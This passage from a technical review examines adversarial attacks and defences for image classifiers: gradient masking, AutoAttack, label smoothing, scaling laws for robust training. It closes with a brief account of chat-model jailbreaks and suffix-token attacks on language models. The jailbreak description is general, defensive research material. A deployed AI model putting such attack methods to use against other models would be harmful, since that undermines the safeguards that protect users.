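FGSM and PGD fail if the gradient is zero or leads to a dead end, even when a harmful change exists elsewhere within the budget. Croce and Hein describe a simple case in which a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy against their adaptive version of PGD with the usual loss, but 40.2% against the full AutoAttack.

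Dividing all of a network's class scores by 1,000 leaves its predictions unchanged and can bring the gradient back. AutoAttack therefore also uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_{π₁} and z_{π₃} are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same.

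Four test results suggest masking:

- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps or more random restarts.
- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack that never uses the network's gradient beats one that does. Square Attack is an example, and so is a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on a different network. A direct attack has more information, so it should win.
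- Accuracy falls unusually slowly as the budget grows, or stays above zero when the attack may change every pixel completely.

A network can pass the standard checks for gradient masking and still mask its gradients. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) report in *Guidance Through Surrogate* that feature scattering generally passed these checks.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on 53 machines with the adversarial logit pairing penalty and reported 27.9% accuracy at 16/255 against attacks of at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the released test code on the released model with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, and accuracy dropped sharply. Their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the attack's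 chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Around some images, the surface was bumpier and lower than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps, but it still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their 27.9% came from different, unreleased models. The re-test therefore broke the published code but did not directly test the 27.9% figure.

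Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested logit pairing more widely in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. On Tiny ImageNet, a second released model's accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6% when they used 400 larger steps and 100 restarts. Adding pairing to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack only from 16.3% to 16.5% on that dataset.

They also tested two methods from Kannan and colleagues that need less computation and use no attack in training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two random unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Both add Gaussian noise to the images, so they closely resemble SPROUT. The attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 16/255 for CIFAR-10.

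| Dataset and training | Default PGD | Strongest PGD | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 16.0% | 6.7% | 11.8% |

On MNIST, the strongest attack took 200 large steps from each of 10,000 starting points. For logit squeezing, one run with those larger steps left 39.0% accuracy, and the restarts removed most of the rest. The gradient-free attack missed most of this weakness, so a good score against one such attack is weak evidence of robustness. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less informative, because even PGD-trained models had very little robustness at 16/255.

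### Label smoothing

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proposed softened labels as a defence that adds almost no training time. In one of their variants, part of each label goes to the class with the lowest score. SPROUT's β drifts the same way, although all images share it. Goibert and Dohmatob reported better robustness against the gradient-based attacks FGSM, multi-step FGSM, C&W and DeepFool.

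In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with a smoothing parameter of 0.9. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the model looked far more robust than a PGD-trained one until they changed the attack.

| Attack | Label smoothing | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| PGD-10 | 64.0% | 52.3% |
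| PGD-20 | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD-20, 18 restarts with varying target classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with the usual loss | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD-20, 20 restarts from starting points that vary the output | 0.15% | 49.1% |
| PGD examples from an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

The smoothed network shows several warning signs. Its accuracy rose by eleven points when PGD took twenty small steps instead of ten larger ones, and adversarial examples made on an ordinary network lowered its accuracy by 67 points more than attacking it directly. Under C&W, its accuracy was 37.8% when the attack started from the original image and 8.5% when it started from a black one, while the accuracy of a PGD-trained network changed by only one point.

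Fu and colleagues trace the effect to the gaps between class scores, which label smoothing keeps small. With ten classes and a smoothing parameter of 0.9, the gap that minimizes the loss is about 0.75. The measured scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 without smoothing.

Fu and colleagues argue that this flattening increases the distance between points where two classes have equal scores. An attack follows the direction in which the correct score drops, which may contain no such point within the budget even when the opposite direction does. Larger steps and new starting points help the attack find the point it missed. The narrow range of scores alone would hardly stop PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Fu and colleagues say they did not find out why smoothing reshapes the network this way.

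Ma and colleagues offer a more specific account, which they call imbalanced gradients. An attack can try to raise the highest wrong score or lower the correct one. Suppose the correct score drops steeply to the right of an image, while the highest wrong score rises gently to the left. Following the sum of the two gradients sends the attack right, where the image may still be classified correctly at the edge of the perturbation budget, even though a change to the left would succeed. Their attack therefore works on one of the two scores for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then on the difference between them.

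They tested this by training networks with a smoothing parameter of 0.5. With smoothing, an ordinarily trained network kept 10.9% accuracy against PGD but 0% against their attack. Smoothing raised the accuracy of PGD-trained networks against PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under their attack went from 44.7% to 44.5%, so the gain did not reflect greater robustness.

Single-step training makes the illusion of robustness larger. Naseer and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with single-step attacks from a wide random start, and as they increased the smoothing, accuracy against PGD-20 rose from 0% to about 75%. When they trained with ten attack steps instead, most of the masking disappeared, presumably because a longer attack gets around the dead ends during training and the network has to learn from the adversarial examples it finds.

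### The evidence on SPROUT

Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with each part of SPROUT separately and in combination. The table shows accuracy against PGD at a budget of 0.03.

| Parts used | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.76% | 0.08% |
| Noise | 12.44% | 9.46% |
| Uniform label smoothing | 15.36% | 5.12% |
| Dirichlet labels | 29.64% | 9.77% |
| Mixup and Dirichlet labels | 17.53% | 7.97% |
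| Noise and Mixup | 41.88% | 40.29% |
| Noise and Dirichlet labels | 55.27% | 53.79% |
| All three | 62.64% | 58.93% |

The Dirichlet labels, SPROUT's new idea, lose two thirds of their apparent robustness between 20 and 100 PGD steps. Uniform smoothing loses the same share, so the learned labels mask gradients much as ordinary soft labels do. Every combination that includes noise loses less than four points. This counts in SPROUT's favour, although a stable score shows only that PGD has stopped making progress, and harmful perturbations may remain.

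The full method of Cheng and colleagues scores 62.6% at 20 steps, while the separate scores of its three parts add up to 42.8%. At 100 steps, the full method scores 58.9%, about three times the separate total of 19.3%. These results do not support Cheng and colleagues' claim that the parts are complementary because the full score is close to the sum of the separate ones. The parts may reinforce one another, but the combination could also be better at hiding its gradients.

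Random restarts hurt SPROUT more than competing methods. Going from one to ten restarts of PGD-20 on the Wide ResNet lowered SPROUT's accuracy from 64.6% to 61.0%, while TRADES lost 0.3 points and PGD training lost 0.7. SPROUT's accuracy was still falling between the eighth and tenth restarts. The paper also reports two different results, 64.3% and 61.2%, for what looks like the same attack of 100 steps with ten restarts. All the main PGD tests used one step size, a fifth of the perturbation budget, and step size was one of the settings that exposed the weakness of label smoothing.

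The strongest evidence for SPROUT is the transfer test, in which examples from ordinary networks did far less damage than direct attacks, as they should. Plain label smoothing failed this test badly. But ordinary networks are weak sources of transfer examples. Kannan and colleagues recommend using networks that went through multi-step adversarial training, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. Cheng and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 500 steps on the Wide ResNet, and accuracy levelled off after about 100.

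Their other evidence is a set of plots in which SPROUT's loss surface is smoother than those of competing methods. The plots follow the method of Engstrom and colleagues, who found a bumpy surface in a model with masked gradients. A smooth surface is much weaker evidence that gradients are not masked. Naseer and colleagues argue that softened labels smooth the loss close to the training images but leave harmful regions further out, and each plot shows only two directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images.

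Nobody appears to have published an independent test of SPROUT with AutoAttack or with an attack designed for it, so its claim to beat adversarial training remains unsettled. A large drop in its robust accuracy seems more likely than not, since logit squeezing, label smoothing and the three soft-label methods in the AutoAttack comparison all fell sharply. The stability that noise brings is the best reason to think SPROUT might do better than those methods.

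### What AutoAttack misses

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. It comes close on conventional defences. Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four parts with their own attacks and re-tested 17 adversarially trained networks, including the three soft-label methods. Their version lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than AutoAttack did.

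Standard attacks can fail against defences with unusual designs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how a defence works. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

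Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show how badly AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. The resulting denoiser changed images very little, and nothing in it blocks gradients by design. Yet an ordinary ResNet-18 with the denoiser in front kept 88% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 75% against AutoAttack's gradient-based parts.

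Because the denoiser barely changes its input, an attacker can skip it and use the classifier's gradient directly, which reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Square Attack also reduced accuracy to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have revealed the weakness.

AutoAttack overestimated robustness after Boytsov and colleagues made two changes. They first used a classifier that had been adversarially trained at 2/255. The resulting model had 41.0% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, but 15.2% on examples transferred from the bare classifier. They then built three such models and picked one at random for each prediction. This ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% on the transferred examples. The tests used 500 images, but the gaps are far larger than the sampling error of about four points.

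RobustBench's rule against randomised models would exclude the ensemble but not the single model, whose score would still be 26 points too high. Boytsov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell slowly as the attack budget grew and stayed above zero even at the largest possible budget, so testing at larger budgets would have shown that something was wrong.

### A test that would settle the question

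The failures above suggest a protocol for SPROUT or any similar method.

1. Release the weights behind the published figures, so that nobody can dispute which model a re-test attacked.
2. Run the full AutoAttack on the whole test set at 8/255, and report accuracy after each of its four parts. If Square Attack beats the gradient-based parts, the gradients are probably masked.
3. Run PGD over a grid of step sizes and step counts, as Mosbach and colleagues recommend, with many restarts and with the varied starting points that broke label smoothing. Continue until more restarts stop lowering accuracy.
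4. Transfer examples from ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same design.
5. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero, and compare the curve with that of a PGD-trained network.
6. Write an adaptive attack. For SPROUT, it could target the two scores separately, as Ma and colleagues do. It could also use the gradients of a second network to steer the direct attack, which is the method of Naseer and colleagues. The ordinary network from which SPROUT starts would be an obvious choice.
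7. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. If two attacks each leave 60% of images correct, but only 40% survive both, robust accuracy is at most 40%.

PGD training and TRADES need to be tested against the same attacks. Their official networks score 44.0% and 53.1% under AutoAttack, so SPROUT has to stay above 53% to support the claim that it beats both. A score between the two would still make SPROUT attractive because of its higher clean accuracy and short training time. If it scored below about 43%, which is the AutoAttack score of single-step training from a random start, its main remaining advantage would be clean accuracy.

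## Whether more compute and data keep raising robustness

Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network scores 44.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best score has since risen to about 75%, mostly through larger networks and far more training images, and AdvXL achieved similar gains on ImageNet. Researchers disagree about how much further scaling can raise robustness. Most of the careful evidence comes from CIFAR-10, because its images are small enough for one team to train hundreds of networks and fit a curve to the results.

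### Why robust training needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning to classify robustly can take many more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs. Their main example is an artificial problem with two classes, in which each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs in one class scatter around a fixed pattern whose entries are all about 1 in size, and inputs in the other scatter around the same pattern with its signs reversed. The learner has to estimate the pattern from noisy examples.

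A simple learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the average as its weights. Suppose d is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and the noise on each number has a standard deviation of 5. With one training example, the learner classifies about 98% of new inputs correctly. Its weights are mostly noise, but on an ordinary input the errors in 3,072 weights largely cancel. An attacker who can move each number by 0.5 can push every number against the sign of its weight. The errors then add up, and accuracy falls to about 1%. Accuracy under attack rises to about 92% with ten training examples and over 99% with twenty.

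Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method avoids the problem. In their setting, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows at least in proportion to ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, while one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Photographs are much more complicated than two clouds of noise, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 needs. But real networks show the same symptom, adversarial overfitting, when they are trained without extra images.

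### Generated images as training data

Researchers first tried training on more photographs, but suitable ones are hard to collect. In 2021 some researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The table shows five entries for one network, the WideResNet-70-16, on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Year | Images added to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
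|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| 2020 | real images | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.25% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a newer diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The 2023 entry scored 4.6 points higher than the 2021 one with half as many generated images, which suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity. The training recipes also differed, so the newer diffusion model probably explains only part of the gain.

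It is surprising that this works, because the diffusion model in the 2023 recipe was trained only on CIFAR-10 and so adds no new photographs. The generator has probably learned what the classes look like in general and can produce plausible variations, which a classifier would otherwise have to work out from 50,000 fixed examples. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found that networks trained on generated images represent images with fewer independent features, and that these features generalise well.

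Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model while training the classifier on attacked images. An extra loss term trains the classifier to match the internal features that the frozen diffusion model computes for the same picture. They report gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, on top of the gains from generated images. A simple classifier built on the diffusion model's features resisted small image changes better than an ordinary network did, but it needed adversarial training to be competitive at the usual perturbation sizes.

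### A scaling law for adversarial training

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Language-model developers use them to decide how to allocate compute. Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fitted such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights, using PGD-10 at 8/255 and the TRADES loss. The training images came from seven generators, in sets of 5 to 100 million, and with rare exceptions each network saw each image once. This gave 233 combinations of network and dataset. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after another neural network has processed them. A lower FID is better, and the generators' scores ranged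 from 1.65 to 35.54.

The central formula, slightly rearranged, is

$$L(N,D,F)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{u}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{v}$$

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N the number of weights, D the number of training images and F the FID. The other constants come from the fit. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it is a floor that scaling them cannot lower. Worse images (higher F) raise both the second term and the floor. The fitted floor is 0.48 with perfect images (F = 0) and 0.56 with images of FID 1.76.

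Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 runs on the highest-quality images, and the two quality exponents to runs on three other datasets. The formula predicted the losses on two datasets left out of the fit. It predicted poorly for the lowest-quality images, so they also fitted a more complicated formula that covers all seven datasets and leads to similar conclusions.

Finding the best split of a compute budget between weights and images requires a formula for the compute of a training run, which is very close to 7,822 × N × D operations for N weights and D images. The corresponding rule for ordinary language-model training is 6 × N × D, where D counts tokens. The multiplier is much larger for adversarial training because each image takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes and a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image. At the best split,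 one percent more weights lowers the loss by as much as one percent more images would. If one of them lowers it by more, shifting compute towards that one reduces the loss further.

The simplest of their fits tracks the lowest loss that any run reached at each compute level, on images of FID 1.76. It gives

$$N^{*}\propto C^{0.56},\qquad D^{*}\propto C^{0.43}$$

where C is the compute. Suppose the best setup for some budget is 100 million weights and 100 million images. With ten times the compute, the number of weights should rise by a factor of 10^0.56, or about 3.6, to 360 million. The number of images should rise by a factor of 10^0.43, or about 2.7, to 270 million. (The two factors multiply to 9.8 instead of 10 because the exponents come from separate fits.)

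The exponents are less certain than two decimal places imply. The formula with the floor gives 0.48 for weights and 0.52 for images, so ten times the compute would call for 3.0 times the weights and 3.3 times the images. On the worst images, the simple fit gives 0.73 and 0.27, or 5.4 times the weights and 1.9 times the images, because adding more poor images helps little. When the images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate.

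Bartoldson and colleagues set out to beat a WideResNet-70-16 that held the record with 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to all the fits, that network was too large for its training set. They spent the same compute training a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images, and reached 71.59%. A smaller network also takes less compute to run. By their formula, using a network half the best size and training it longer to compensate adds only about 10% to the training compute.

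Their largest run trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million generated images, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. By the 7,822 rule, the run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly six times the compute of the smaller network. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.1 points higher, a gain of about 0.8 points per doubling of compute.

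### The predicted ceiling

With perfect training images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level and estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's best graphics processors.

That number is a rough estimate. It extends the curve to four billion times the compute of the largest run behind the fit, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so a small error in an exponent would change it enormously. The fit also covers only WideResNets. The slow growth in robustness is much better supported, because the formula predicted the results of the new runs well enough for them to set a record.

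A limit below 100% was harder to explain, so the researchers looked at the images. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals, and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The people did 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals.

If people got all of the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, and GPT-4's would be 85.3%. The human figure is very close to the predicted ceiling.

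Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer matched their labels. About 39% of these showed a convincing object of the wrong class, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed nothing recognisable. In an image 32 pixels wide, changing every pixel by 8/255 is enough to alter the image this much when the attack follows the gradients of a robust network, because those gradients tend to point towards things people can see.

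Removing the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%. The network is therefore closer to human performance than the leaderboard suggests, but it is still 17 percentage points below the human estimate.

The study is small, and its three participants were team members who knew its purpose. The attack was also aimed at the network. An attack aimed at human weaknesses might fool people more often, so 90.5% does not measure how robust human vision is. But the evidence for invalid images does not depend much on the exact percentage. Bartoldson and colleagues also found early signs that the attacks used in training create images that contradict their labels.

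### Evidence that scaling is inefficient

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, came to a more pessimistic view a year earlier. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 for more than ten thousand GPU-hours, varying the size of the network, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, the length of training, and whether the training set included a million generated images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and fitted a power law:

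$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times C^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, so a network at 60% would rise to 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in compute would raise them almost ninefold. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that scaling compute is neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve robustness.

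The results from Debenedetti and colleagues and from Livermore conflict less than the titles suggest, and Bhavya Kailkhura worked on both. In the 2023 runs, extra compute went into larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over at most a million generated images. Under those conditions, the data term in the Livermore formula barely changes, and most of the compute is wasted. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found that generated images were among the strongest predictors of robust accuracy, and that network size mattered more when training included them. Their exponent is also rounded to one digit, and their curve fits only moderately well (R² = 0.76). Still, a gain of 0.8 points per doubling is slow even when compute is split well, and gaining ten more points would take thousands of times the compute if that rate held.

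A much larger range of data appears in the study of 36 vision models that came up in connection with AdvXL. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Across all the models it followed

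$$\text{attack success rate}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

By this formula, the rate falls about 13 points, from about 36% to about 23%, as the data grows 18,000-fold from 1.2 million images to 22 billion. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, four times the drop for a tenfold increase in data. The effects of model size and data are hard to separate because larger models usually had larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59).

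Selecting images carefully helped more than using more of them. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images only came close to matching it. CLIP models, which learn from loosely filtered web captions, mostly did worse than the size of their datasets would predict.

These attacks are black-box, though, and none of them adapts to the model or searches for the worst case. Zimmerli and colleagues covered images with geometric masks, added random noise, placed other objects in the scene, and used collections of blurred or artistic pictures. The changes are often plainly visible. A model can do well on them and still score 0% under AutoAttack, as OpenAI's CLIP does at 4/255. The study therefore provides good evidence that scale helps with unusual pictures, but almost none about robustness to an attacker who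 can compute gradients.

### The current CIFAR-10 record

The highest reliable accuracy published for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 appears to be 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using a ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer with patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

Transformers had done poorly on CIFAR-10 because they overfit small datasets, and generated images solved that problem. Trained only on CIFAR-10 images, the smaller ViT-B/2 reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy against PGD-40. Trained only on generated images, it reached 94.4% and 73.6%, and a mix with 10% real images worked about as well.

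They also separated the effects of size and training time. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy with 50 million generated images.

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Changing both factors gave 3.7 points, compared with about one point for changing only one, which fits the Livermore advice to scale the network and the data together. If an epoch is the usual 50,000 images, the longest run processed 500 million, as many as the WideResNet-94-16 run. At the reported speed, it would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, or about 230 chip-days. Scaling laws fitted to WideResNets probably do not apply unchanged to transformers, so better architectures may still change how robustness grows with compute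 and data.

The public leaderboard, RobustBench, does not include this network. Its top entry is the WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71%, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks first in June 2026. The second entry is the same WideResNet with an operator called MeanSparse, added after training to suppress small variations in the network's internal features. Its accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10%, slightly below the first entry, under a stronger version of PGD that works around the operator.

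### Why the remaining errors are hard to remove

Two studies from 2026 compare robust networks with human perception and find large differences that scaling has not removed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) looks at all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For the class "cat", these inputs include photographs of cats but also countless patterns that look like noise to a person.

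Salvatore and colleagues sampled the images that a network confidently assigns to a class by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. They then measured how many independent directions the samples varied in. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and for an ordinary network the samples varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of a class varied in about 10. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every image of a dog or truck lies close to some point in it, so a small change is enough to make the network classify the image as a cat. Across the 18 networks they tested, the more robust ones had smaller regions. The best had about 250 directions, which is still about 25 times the figure for photographs.

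The measurement itself partly depends on robustness. Sampling starts from noise and stops once the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its sample is still mostly the original noise, which varies in every direction. Part of the correlation would therefore appear regardless of the region's true shape. The samples themselves are more convincing evidence. For the most robust networks, a few classes produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but most samples still looked like noise.

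Adversarial training does not seem to give networks human-like categories either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the classifiers confidently disagree, and asked sixty people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures where it was one of the two that disagreed, while the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

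The average of about 50% follows from the design, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given answer. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A higher AutoAttack score, which measures accuracy under attack, does not guarantee better agreement with people.

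### Whether robustness has to cost clean accuracy

Some researchers think that a robust network must lose clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known argument for this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, again with an artificial problem. Suppose each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct label 95% of the time and is too large for the attack to reverse. Each input also has 10,000 weak features, which each average 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1.

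The average of the weak features gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attack that shifts each of them by 0.06 reverses the average, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so it is robust but almost five points less accurate on clean data. More data does not help, because the weak features do predict the label and the attack can reverse them.

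But photographs may not work like this. People recognise both the clean image and, in most cases, the attacked one, so features that are accurate and robust must exist, and a network may just need more examples to learn them. Schmidt and colleagues described this problem, which shrinks as data grows. The invalid images in the Livermore study show that the pessimists are right about some images, since an attack at 8/255 can make a small picture look like another class. Invalid images make up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set at that budget, and a smaller budget should produce fewer.

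The results favour the reply, at least for most of the loss in clean accuracy. From 2020 to 2023, generated images raised the clean accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 from 85.3% to 93.3%, while its robust accuracy rose by more than 13 points. Bunzel gives a clean accuracy of 95.3% for a closely related WideResNet after ordinary training, so the loss shrank from ten points to about two. AdvXL raised both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet.

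This comparison favors the robust network, because the ordinary one was trained on only the original 50,000 images. Ordinary networks also improve with more data, and the best one on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5% accuracy. The ten most robust networks in Bunzel's data trail the best ordinary networks by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. A fair test would be to train the same network with and without the attack on the same 50 million generated images.

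The much larger gap on CIFAR-100 also fits the data argument. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, but they are spread over 100 classes, which leaves 500 per class instead of 5,000. Even compared with ordinary networks of the same design, robust networks lose an average of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

Other methods try to recover clean accuracy without more data. The simplest is to combine two networks. MixedNUTS, a RobustBench entry, mixes the outputs of an ordinary ResNet-152 and a robust WideResNet-70-16, and reaches 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy. The robust network alone would probably have scored around two points lower on clean accuracy and one point higher on robust accuracy. Mixing requires running both networks on every image.

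*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) produces a single network instead. One copy of the network trains on clean images and a second on PGD-10 examples, each with its own learning rate and weight decay. A third set of weights is a running average of the two. The copies train separately for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, the method periodically overwrites both with the average to keep them close enough to average. Training the clean-image copy adds about a tenth to the compute, and storing the two extra sets of weights takes more memory.

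On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-32-10 trained this way reached 91.0% clean accuracy and 52.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.3% and 46.1% for plain PGD training. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 57.7% to 66.7% and AutoAttack accuracy from 25.6% to 26.9%. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 at 4/255 improved from 64.0% to 65.5% on clean images and from 35.0% to 35.9% under attack.

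The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak, since Pang and colleagues got 52.2% under AutoAttack from a slightly deeper network just by raising the weight decay. Tuning may therefore explain most of the gain in robust accuracy, but the gain in clean accuracy looks real. RobustBench also lists a WideResNet-34-10, trained without generated images, with 88.7% clean accuracy and 57.8% robust accuracy. Compared with that network, Generalist shows the familiar trade-off, with clean accuracy 2.3 points higher and robust accuracy 4.9 points lower.

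Training with generated data gave better results than any of these methods on the same leaderboard. A WideResNet-28-10, which is smaller than either network, reached 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% robust accuracy after training with 20 million generated images. It needed a far longer training run, so Generalist and similar methods make most sense for developers who lack the compute for one or have no good generator for their kind of image.

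## Whether these methods carry over to language models

Adversarial training on images relies on attacks that take little computation and on a limit to how much they can change the picture, so it stays recognisable. Neither is available for language models, because their input is text. Since 2020, researchers have still adapted many of the ideas, usually by perturbing the model's internal representations instead of the words, or by training a second model to write the attacks.

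### What changes with text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack on an image can change a pixel value slightly, such as from 100 to 102, but an attack on text can only replace one token with another, so it cannot take a small step along the gradient.

Text also has no natural perturbation budget. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a chat model gives help it was trained to refuse, and the user may write anything at any length. Researchers often limit the form of the attack instead, for example to a short string of tokens added after the request. That still leaves too many options to try them all, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens.

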